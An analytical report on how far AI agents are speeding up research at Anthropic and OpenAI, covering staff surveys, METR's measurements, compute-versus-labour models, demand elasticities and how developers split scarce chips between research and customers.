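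Staff surveys suggest large gains. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times the level without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff gave quick answers and one person's gain is not the same as faster progress for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

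Even an accurate figure for labour would need to be converted into progress, and the conversion depends on how much experiments hold researchers back. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a labour uplift of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the requirement at about 5 times and attributes a figure of around 8 times to a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

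The table applies these three conversions to the two staff estimates. It assumes that the staff estimates are correct and that a given percentage increase in labour productivity always adds the same percentage to the pace of progress.

| Labour uplift needed to double progress | Pace of progress at 4 times the labour | Pace of progress at 12 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
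| About 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| About 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The disagreement about how much a given uplift speeds up progress matters about as much as the threefold gap between the March and October polls. A 4-fold uplift speeds up progress more under Redwood Research's figure than a 12-fold uplift does under Anthropic's.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

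METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to measure progress at a frontier developer. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and spending on agents over time.

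METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

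Earlier estimates were lower. Zvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae. With so few models, a few more data points can still move the estimate noticeably, so recent acceleration is hard to establish.

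METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, and says that most of this comes from AI assisting human researchers. This is better evidence for the premise than any survey, because a given increase in training compute now brings a larger gain in capability than it used to. But final training runs use only part of research compute. Anthropic may have doubled its pace by giving its researchers and agents many more chips for experiments.

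Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive. With the same research compute, progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. If Anthropic also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and in proportional terms labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

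Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic having an incentive to expand research compute in proportion to the labour uplift. In his model, a proportional increase is optimal for a company with a fixed staff that can rent chips at a constant price, provided that every unit of research effort is equally valuable. If the value of research rises only with the square root of effort, the optimal amount of compute grows with the uplift to the power of about 0.35, so a fourfold uplift justifies only 1.6 times as much compute. The contribution of research compute therefore depends on figures that Anthropic has not published.

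In the same model, quadrupling research compute without any labour uplift would make progress 1.9 times as fast, so progress per chip would fall by more than half. With a fourfold labour uplift from automated researchers, progress per chip would stay the same. Automated researchers could therefore make a large expansion of research compute worthwhile by offsetting diminishing returns, even if the average research chip achieved no more than before.

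METR's figures have other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Most seriously, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

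Anthropic's official position has also moved closer to METR's. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version had a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

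In November Anthropic added to its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already met that definition. The prospectus is weaker evidence than METR's measurements because the statement appears among the risk factors, where companies have a legal reason to mention anything that might happen, and because fast progress may also attract investors.

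### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can double its pace of progress once without starting an acceleration that continues by itself. With compute and human labour fixed, it continues only if the return to research, multiplied by the feedback from better algorithms to research effort, exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues split that feedback into two parts that they can estimate:

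return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

Based on the available data, the condition requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, while gains of 15% would multiply it by about 4.

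The 9% figure comes from engineers' reported productivity gains, so it has the same problems as staff surveys. It also predates METR's assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. A 9% productivity gain from each point is too small for algorithms to keep accelerating on fixed compute, but it makes research more valuable and so could still justify moving chips to research.

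Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, because AI will improve some parts of model training much more than others.

**Example – A growth spurt that ends**

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI agents can improve only one of them. If they make that process ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. However good the agents become, they cannot quite double overall efficiency until they can improve the other process too.

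A spurt of this kind could double the pace of progress for a year. METR's confidence interval and the short period since October 2025 don't rule this out.

### Estimating whether thinking can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu try to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers' thinking and experiment compute from the past behaviour of AI companies. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The higher the elasticity, the more this should have raised compute per researcher. A company that minimises its costs follows:

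ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

Here E is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line gives σ.

The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu combined headcounts, wages from accounts and job advertisements, chip rental prices and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They also allowed for permanent differences between companies. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and thinking strong substitutes.

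For the version with frontier-sized experiments, Whitfill and Wu replace E with the number of experiments, E/T, where T is the compute needed to train the best current model. Each experiment now costs r·T, which gives:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln(T)

In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but zero is well within the margin of error. At zero, experiments and thinking are perfect complements, so more thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

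The two versions give different estimates because models grew while chips became cheaper. The first attributes the growth in compute per researcher to cheaper chips, which implies that companies readily substitute compute for researchers. In the second, which accounts for the growth in model size, relative prices explain almost none of the remaining growth in compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu prefer the second because adding model size should not have changed the estimate so much if the first were correct.

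However, the data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute at each company, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training spending to every company and year. This makes research compute a constant fraction of training compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, and it is hard to estimate how companies trade experiments against researchers. One critic also calculated that the method implies around $30 million of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that an undercount would not bias the estimate if it were unrelated to relative prices, but they agreed that it should increase uncertainty. They plan randomised trials, which could avoid many of these problems.

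### The argument about compute bottlenecks

If agents produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them, as people who doubt an intelligence explosion expect, additional experiment compute becomes more valuable. In the production function, the research gained from one more unit of experiment compute is:

γ·(R/E)^(1/σ)

This quantity rises when agents increase total research effort R while E stays the same, and a given increase in R raises it most when σ is small. The table assumes that experiments and thinking start at equal levels with equal weight, and that agents then quadruple thinking. The frontier-sized version uses σ = 0.1, which is close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate and still allows a little substitution.

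| Elasticity of substitution | Total research effort | Research gained from one more chip for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (frontier-sized experiments) | 1.08 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 (intermediate) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2.58 (experiments of any size) | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |

In the first row, quadrupling the thinking makes research only 8% faster, which supports the objection that progress won't be explosive with a fixed number of chips. But adding one more chip for experiments now contributes more than twice as much to research as it did before, so the company gains more by moving chips to research.

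One reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for agents. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu accepted this logic but pointed out that it fails if experiments have to be run at frontier scale. A company that uses every efficiency gain to build a better model still needs just as many chips for a frontier-scale test. It could instead hold its target capability constant for a while, so that each experiment needs fewer chips.

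The more important question is whether smaller experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pre-training is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier-sized ones. If that is right, some of the most valuable improvements barely show up in small tests, and automated researchers would need large experiments to find them. The safety project whose result didn't transfer cleanly to production models also suggests that small experiments may not be enough, but it is a single case.

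Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build the bottleneck into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, and slower growth in compute slows the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Compute and task length both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the model but cannot show what would happen if AI did most of the thinking and compute stopped growing. The model rules out explosive progress from software alone by assumption.

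METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would be significant bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic is also adding compute rapidly, so the finding is weak evidence about research with a fixed number of chips.

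Human judgement could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. In its model the tasks are complements, so making agents more efficient helps less and less while people still have to do some of the tasks. Anthropic replies that most AI progress is incremental and depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. If so, automated researchers don't need to be as brilliant as sceptics suppose, but they do need a lot of compute for experiments.

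### How many chips 30,000 research agents need

Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If all of these came from that platform, each agent averaged about one decision every 80 seconds.

Anthropic has not published how many tokens its agents write or how many its chips produce, so both have to be assumptions here:

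- In the central case, an agent writes 1,000 tokens for each decision, including its reasoning. One H100e produces 100 tokens a second, allowing for the time it spends reading earlier text. The agents then write about 373,000 tokens a second in total and need about 3,700 H100e.

- In the high case, an agent writes 5,000 tokens for each decision and one H100e produces only 30 a second. The agents then need about 62,000 H100e.

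The supervision project provides a rough check. It used $18,000 of compute over 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for one H100e, that would rent 7.5 H100e per agent, or 225,000 for 30,000 agents. Anthropic doesn't separate the cost of running the agents from the cost of running their experiments, so this estimate is better treated as covering both.

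Anthropic's spending gives a range for its total compute. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion, which imply costs of $17.5 billion, or $15.5 billion without a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Compute cost at most $15.5 billion and at least $5.0 billion, the amount spent under short-term commitments alone. At the same $3 an hour, that range is about 750,000 to 2.3 million H100e. The true figure is probably well above the lower limit, because Anthropic also has large multi-year contracts.

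| | H100e needed | Share of 2.3 million H100e | Share of 750,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agents, central case | 3,700 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Running the agents, high case | 62,000 | 3% | 8% |
| Agents and experiments, at the supervision project's cost | 225,000 | 10% | 30% |

Running 30,000 agents probably takes a small part of Anthropic's compute, though this estimate could be too low if its other platforms run many more agents. The share could also rise quickly. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold from a low level. Ten times as many agents at Anthropic would need less than 2% of the larger fleet in the central case and 26% in the high case.

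The agents' experiments could take far more compute than the agents themselves. If each of the 30,000 agents constantly used a server with eight H100 chips, their experiments would occupy 240,000 H100e, about 65 times the central estimate for running the agents. Many agents write code or analyse results and need no such server, while an agent testing a frontier-sized model could need thousands of chips. Anthropic could therefore add many more agents without taking much compute from customers, but giving them all enough chips to test their ideas would take much more.

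## Customer demand and company decisions when chips are short

Whether research agents get enough chips for their experiments depends partly on what customers will pay for the same chips. Customer spending has grown quickly. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew faster still, from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this pace would mean roughly 80-fold growth in a year and considers it almost certainly unsustainable.

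OpenAI's leaders say a shortage of chips held back sales. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, believes more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and it earned about $10 billion a year per gigawatt throughout. Friar has endorsed that ratio as a rule of thumb, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. But the steady ratio doesn't show that chips limited sales, because revenue also helps pay for chips, and the two could rise together even if no customer had to wait. The ratio is also an average over all of OpenAI's chips, including those used for research, so it is a poor guide to what one more chip for serving customers would earn.

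Growth has also been uneven. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $50 billion at the end of September 2026 but stayed roughly flat through November, about 20% below the company's goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Two flat months are too few to show that demand is running out. OpenAI expects revenue of nearly $105 billion in 2027, according to The Information, as relayed in Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

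Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage than executives' statements, because they reflect what companies pay. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells, had risen by about 30% that year. New AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which should make existing chips cheaper to rent. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause of the increase is the expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the price doesn't show whether companies want the chips for running experiments or for serving customers, because the rent is the same for both.

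### How customers respond to cheaper and better models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI models. The estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same openly available model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could compare sales of identical models. Comparing different models would understate how much customers respond to price, because better models usually cost more and also sell more.

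Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.55 when they controlled only for the date and for features such as speed, and 1.08 when they also compared sellers of the same model. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers, is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. If AI became ten times as efficient and customers received the whole saving, an elasticity of 1.11 would increase serving compute by about 30%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 1.54, so serving compute could end up anywhere from about half to about 3.5 times its former level.

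Even this wide range is probably too high for the market as a whole. Much of the response comes from customers who switch to a cheaper seller of the same model, which moves chips from one company's customers to another's without raising total use. OpenRouter's software does some of this switching, because it can select a seller automatically and takes price into account. Demirer and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains are unlikely to increase total spending on AI in the short run, but they leave open a larger response over several years as firms find new uses for AI. The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, no longer lists an elasticity among its main findings.

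A discount in the summer of 2026 provides a test with much larger price changes. OpenRouter halved the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices, which brought the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of the more powerful Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose only 1.1-fold. Dividing the increases for Luna and Terra by the increase for Sol implies price elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

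These figures also overstate how much the whole market responded. About three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. The models had been on sale for less than three weeks before the discount, so their use might have grown quickly anyway. The price of each model doubled when OpenRouter's discount ended, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount, so something other than price must have been increasing demand.

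A single company can have good reason to keep its chips in serving rather than move them to research, even if lower prices barely increase total demand, because it can win customers from competitors. If OpenAI lowers its prices and takes customers from Anthropic, OpenAI needs more serving chips and Anthropic needs fewer.

Better models can also attract customers without lower prices. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed fairly constant in 2025. Many customers bought better models instead of paying less for the same capability. The benchmark score of the model used for the median token rose from about 0.30 to 0.44 during the year, and total use grew rapidly. An elasticity that holds quality constant does not include this growth.

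But customers didn't always want the best model. At the end of 2025, nine tenths of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower, while the best available model scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the most capable models and people translating text used the least capable. Releasing a better model didn't always increase total use either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor in the weeks after its launch, whereas Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model that one coding app offered for free, seemed to add new use.

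None of these measurements covers systems close to superintelligence. OpenRouter's customers chose among models that helped with fairly short tasks, and many could get similar help elsewhere. Customers might pay far more for a system that could run an entire project, because they would compare its price with a team's wages. Many more people could also start using agents. In June 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 million people used agents, compared with about a billion who used ChatGPT (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*). But early adopters probably value agents more than other people do, so 50 times as many users might not bring in 50 times the revenue.

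According to 李 in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, Sam Altman expects people to use more AI if its price falls tenfold, just as they would use more electricity. This is almost certainly right, but it doesn't establish that AI use would rise more than tenfold, as it would have to for serving compute to grow.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with scarce chips

Altman said that choosing between uses of scarce compute almost always goes badly and that he would rather "flood the market", according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. OpenAI's huge purchases of computing capacity are consistent with this preference, but Friar expected the company to remain short of compute throughout 2026, so it would still have to choose.

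At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and each researcher in the top tenth used more than $7,000 (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. OpenAI gave up that much revenue only if it could have sold all the same tokens to customers, but during a shortage it probably could have sold some of them. The figures don't show whether the chips had been serving customers, had been used for other research or came from new data centres.

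But in December, Brockman told staff in a memo that revenue would be OpenAI's most important business measure and that greater efficiency would let the company "put compute to revenue-generating purposes", according to Mint. He also wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build a new capability for customers who could pay for it before making it available to everyone. This is the clearest statement by an OpenAI leader that some of the chips freed by efficiency should go to serving products.

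OpenAI's finances could also explain the memo. The company expected to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, Denar.mk reports. By November it had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted from investors, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, and it planned to sell shares to the public in 2027. Sales are worth more to a company in this position, so the memo is weak evidence that research has become less productive. Brockman also told staff to pursue "time-discounted revenue", which includes future sales, so research that leads to better products could still meet the goal.

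In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used most of its compute for research and internal work, even though customers wanted more than it could supply. Its revenue was almost seven times its cost of serving customers, so turning customers away was expensive. The simplest interpretation is that Anthropic's managers thought the last chip assigned to research was worth more than the sales it could have brought in.

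However, Anthropic may not have chosen this exact split. It buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and its managers may have underestimated customer demand. Halting a large training run to serve customers would have delayed the next model. Anthropic could have ended the shortage by raising prices until demand matched its compute, but it may have kept prices steady to avoid driving customers to competitors. The customers it turned away may have been willing to pay less than the average customer.

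Mint reports that among about 120,000 companies that used tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September. OpenAI's improved coding tools, rather than Anthropic's chip shortage, could explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a developer can lose market share this quickly, which makes it risky to move chips from serving customers to research.

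When Anthropic rented more chips in May 2026, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for several paid plans, Fortune (2026) reports. It also stopped lowering limits at busy hours for some subscribers and let outside developers use its Opus models more, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some of the new capacity therefore went to serving customers. The overall effect on the split between serving and research is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much of the new capacity went to each, and a company is more likely to announce higher limits than larger experiments.

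A product may be withdrawn for reasons other than the developer wanting its chips for research. In June 2026, users were asking for the return of Anthropic's Fable 5, but Big Technology links its absence to the US government. Delaying a product for safety reasons can also free chips that would have served it, even if the value of research hasn't changed.

Price cuts are also evidence about the shortage, because a company with too few chips would normally have little reason to lower its prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, but left the price of Sol unchanged. It describes customers as increasingly interested in price and says that cheap Chinese models have added to the pressure. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI attributes the cuts to more efficient models, so they could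 reflect cheaper serving, stronger competition or both. Later in the year OpenAI and Anthropic each priced a new top model 20% below its predecessor, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

### Why xAI and Google rent chips to a competitor

xAI built its Colossus data centres to develop and run its own models. In May 2026 it nevertheless agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with capacity equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Further deals followed. Anthropic may pay its parent company up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and Tom's Hardware puts the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once xAI delivers all the capacity.

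If xAI's managers had expected these chips to earn more in their own research, they should have kept them. The rental is therefore evidence against a general shift of chips to research. It fits better with compute moving to the developers that can earn the most from it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else because they earn the most from compute. The value of research in a race also depends on the chance of winning, so it could be higher at Anthropic than at xAI even if both had equally good automated researchers.

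Other explanations are plausible. SpaceX, which acquired xAI, was preparing to go public, and a large contract would make its business look stronger. xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so it could rent out some capacity and still have more for its own research than before. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, in which case even a company with valuable research might accept the offer. The arrangement also may not last. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so xAI could take back the chips if research became much more valuable to it.

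Google also supplies a competitor while running its own frontier developer. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running Gemini models for businesses and renting chips to other companies. The rest supports Google DeepMind's other work and products such as recommendation systems. This split is from a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether chips are moving to or from research.

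Google's contract with Anthropic is better evidence about the future. Anthropic has committed to at least $114.5 billion of Google's capacity from April 2026 to July 2033. Google may prefer a reliable customer to uncertain gains from its own research. It also owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic succeeds. Anthropic can use the chips for research even though Google counts the capacity as cloud business, so the contract doesn't necessarily reduce the number of chips used for research worldwide.

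### What makes chips hard to move

Long contracts limit how quickly a company can change its total compute. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. This gives it a strong reason to use the chips, but no direct reason to favor customers over research or vice versa. A long contract can restrict the supplier more. If DeepMind suddenly needed more chips, Google would find it hard to reclaim those it has promised to Anthropic. However, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

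The type of chip matters too. OpenAI trains new models on its most advanced systems and moves much of its inference to cheaper ones, according to Techzine's *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company*. A large training run also needs many chips in one place with very fast connections between them, so clusters that serve customers from several locations may be a poor substitute, even with the same total capacity. Anthropic has reduced this problem with software that assigns work to four families of chips, but Forlini notes that building it took years of investment.

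A company could move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers much more easily than to a frontier training run, because these research agents can run on serving chips, even in scattered data centres. The agents' larger experiments would still need suitable clusters.

Customers usually want quick answers, while most research can wait, so it makes sense to place serving chips where they can respond fastest. The advantage may be small for many users, however. Demirer and colleagues found that a 10% longer wait for the first word was associated with only about 1.3% less use. Voice assistants and other products that need instant responses are probably more sensitive to delays.

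Chips in a partner's cloud are the hardest to move to research, because the developer may not control them. Suppose a developer controls 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, while a partner uses another 25 to serve the developer's models. Research then uses 48% of the 125 units. Even if the developer moved all its own chips to research, the share would rise only to 80%.

**Example – Using quiet hours for research**

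Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. Customers need 60 of them during the eight busiest hours of the day and 30 during the other sixteen. The developer runs research on the remaining 40 units all day and on another 30 during the sixteen quieter hours. On average, research then uses 60 units and customers use 40, so research's share is 60% even though the developer keeps 60% of its chips available to customers at busy times. If the spare chips stood idle instead, research and customers would each use an average of 40 units, and research's share of the compute in use would be 50%.

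Work that can stop and restart easily is best suited to the hours when customer demand is low. A developer could generate synthetic data, run small experiments or have a model attempt practice problems for reinforcement learning, then save the results and return the chips when customers come back. Large training runs are less suitable because thousands of chips have to stop and resume together. Moving work between chips also takes time, so very short lulls may be useless.

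Anthropic's former limits on Claude Code at busy hours indicate that customer demand varied over the day. Companies can use spare chips in quiet hours for research at little extra cost, but this spare capacity could shrink as customers leave agents running overnight.

### Pauses and limits on research

Developers may also hold back research because they consider it dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August and September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Constantin reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and that he had already signed an open letter asking the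 US government to pace AI development. Even so, OpenAI was using research agents heavily. It reported the same day that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

The effect of pausing large training runs on the research share depends on how the freed chips are used. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and normally uses 60 for research, including 20 for large training runs. If it halts the large runs for three months, it frees an average of 5 units over the year.

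| Use of the freed chips | Research share over the year |
|---|---|
| Smaller experiments or research agents | 60% |
| Serving customers | 55% |
| None (idle) | 58% |

A short pause in training therefore moves little computing capacity from research to customers, and it moves none if other research takes over the chips. A developer with customers waiting would have a good reason to give them the capacity, if the chips were suitable for serving them. If the pause also covered research agents and experiments, the chips would have fewer other research uses.

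A lasting limit on the growth of research compute would matter much more. If the same developer's total compute tripled every year but its research compute could grow by only 50%, the research share would fall from 60% to 30% after one year and 15% after two. Research compute would still have more than doubled. This assumes that customers would use all the other chips, so serving compute would have to grow about 19-fold in two years. If demand didn't grow that fast, the developer would probably buy fewer chips, and the research share would fall less.

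If only one developer limited its research, competitors could rent the chips it no longer needed, and the share of the world's AI chips used for research might barely change. A shared limit would prevent this and would also weaken the incentive to put chips into research just to keep up with rivals. A limit on releasing powerful models could instead increase research's share. A developer that could use its best model internally but not sell it would have fewer uses for its serving chips, and research would be the obvious place to put them.

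## What company accounts show about the research share

Company accounts are the most direct evidence of how AI developers divide their compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute directly, but analysts have had to estimate Anthropic's from three ordinary categories of cost:

- **Cost of revenue** is what a company spends to deliver the things it sells. For an AI developer this is mostly inference for paying customers.
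- **Research and development** (R&D) includes compute for experiments and training runs. It also includes the company's own use of its models, whether or not the work is research.
- **Sales and marketing** may include inference for free users, because free access helps to attract paying customers.

Anthropic also reports a total for compute and infrastructure. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, its costs include fees to cloud providers, data centre costs and rent, equipment leases and energy. Subtracting the cost of serving from this total leaves research and internal use. This gives a share of spending, which will differ from the share of chips if some chips cost more than others.

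### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

The first three rows below are figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, and the last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (filed) | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure (filed) | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue (filed) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
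| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Adding the highest estimate for free users raises these limits to 49% and 34%. Research and internal use therefore took at least 51% in the first period and at least 66% in the second.

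The share very probably rose, but the two lower limits don't prove it, because the true figure for 2025 could have been well above 51%. It would have been 56% if free access had cost nothing. For it to reach 66%, about 23% of the cost of revenue in 2025 would also have to have been something other than compute, such as customer support, with no such costs in 2026. This is unlikely. A change in Anthropic's accounting methods could also have changed the share, since the company runs all its work on shared compute and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

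Anthropic's compute spending grew by $6.6 billion between the two periods. About 71% of the increase went to research and internal use, 21% to paying customers and at most 8% to free users. Research and internal use therefore made up a larger share of the added spending than of the earlier spending.

### How well outsiders had estimated the split

Before the filing, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a research share of 60%. The research figure came from a report in The Information on what Anthropic spent to train its models. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost the other 60% of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion.

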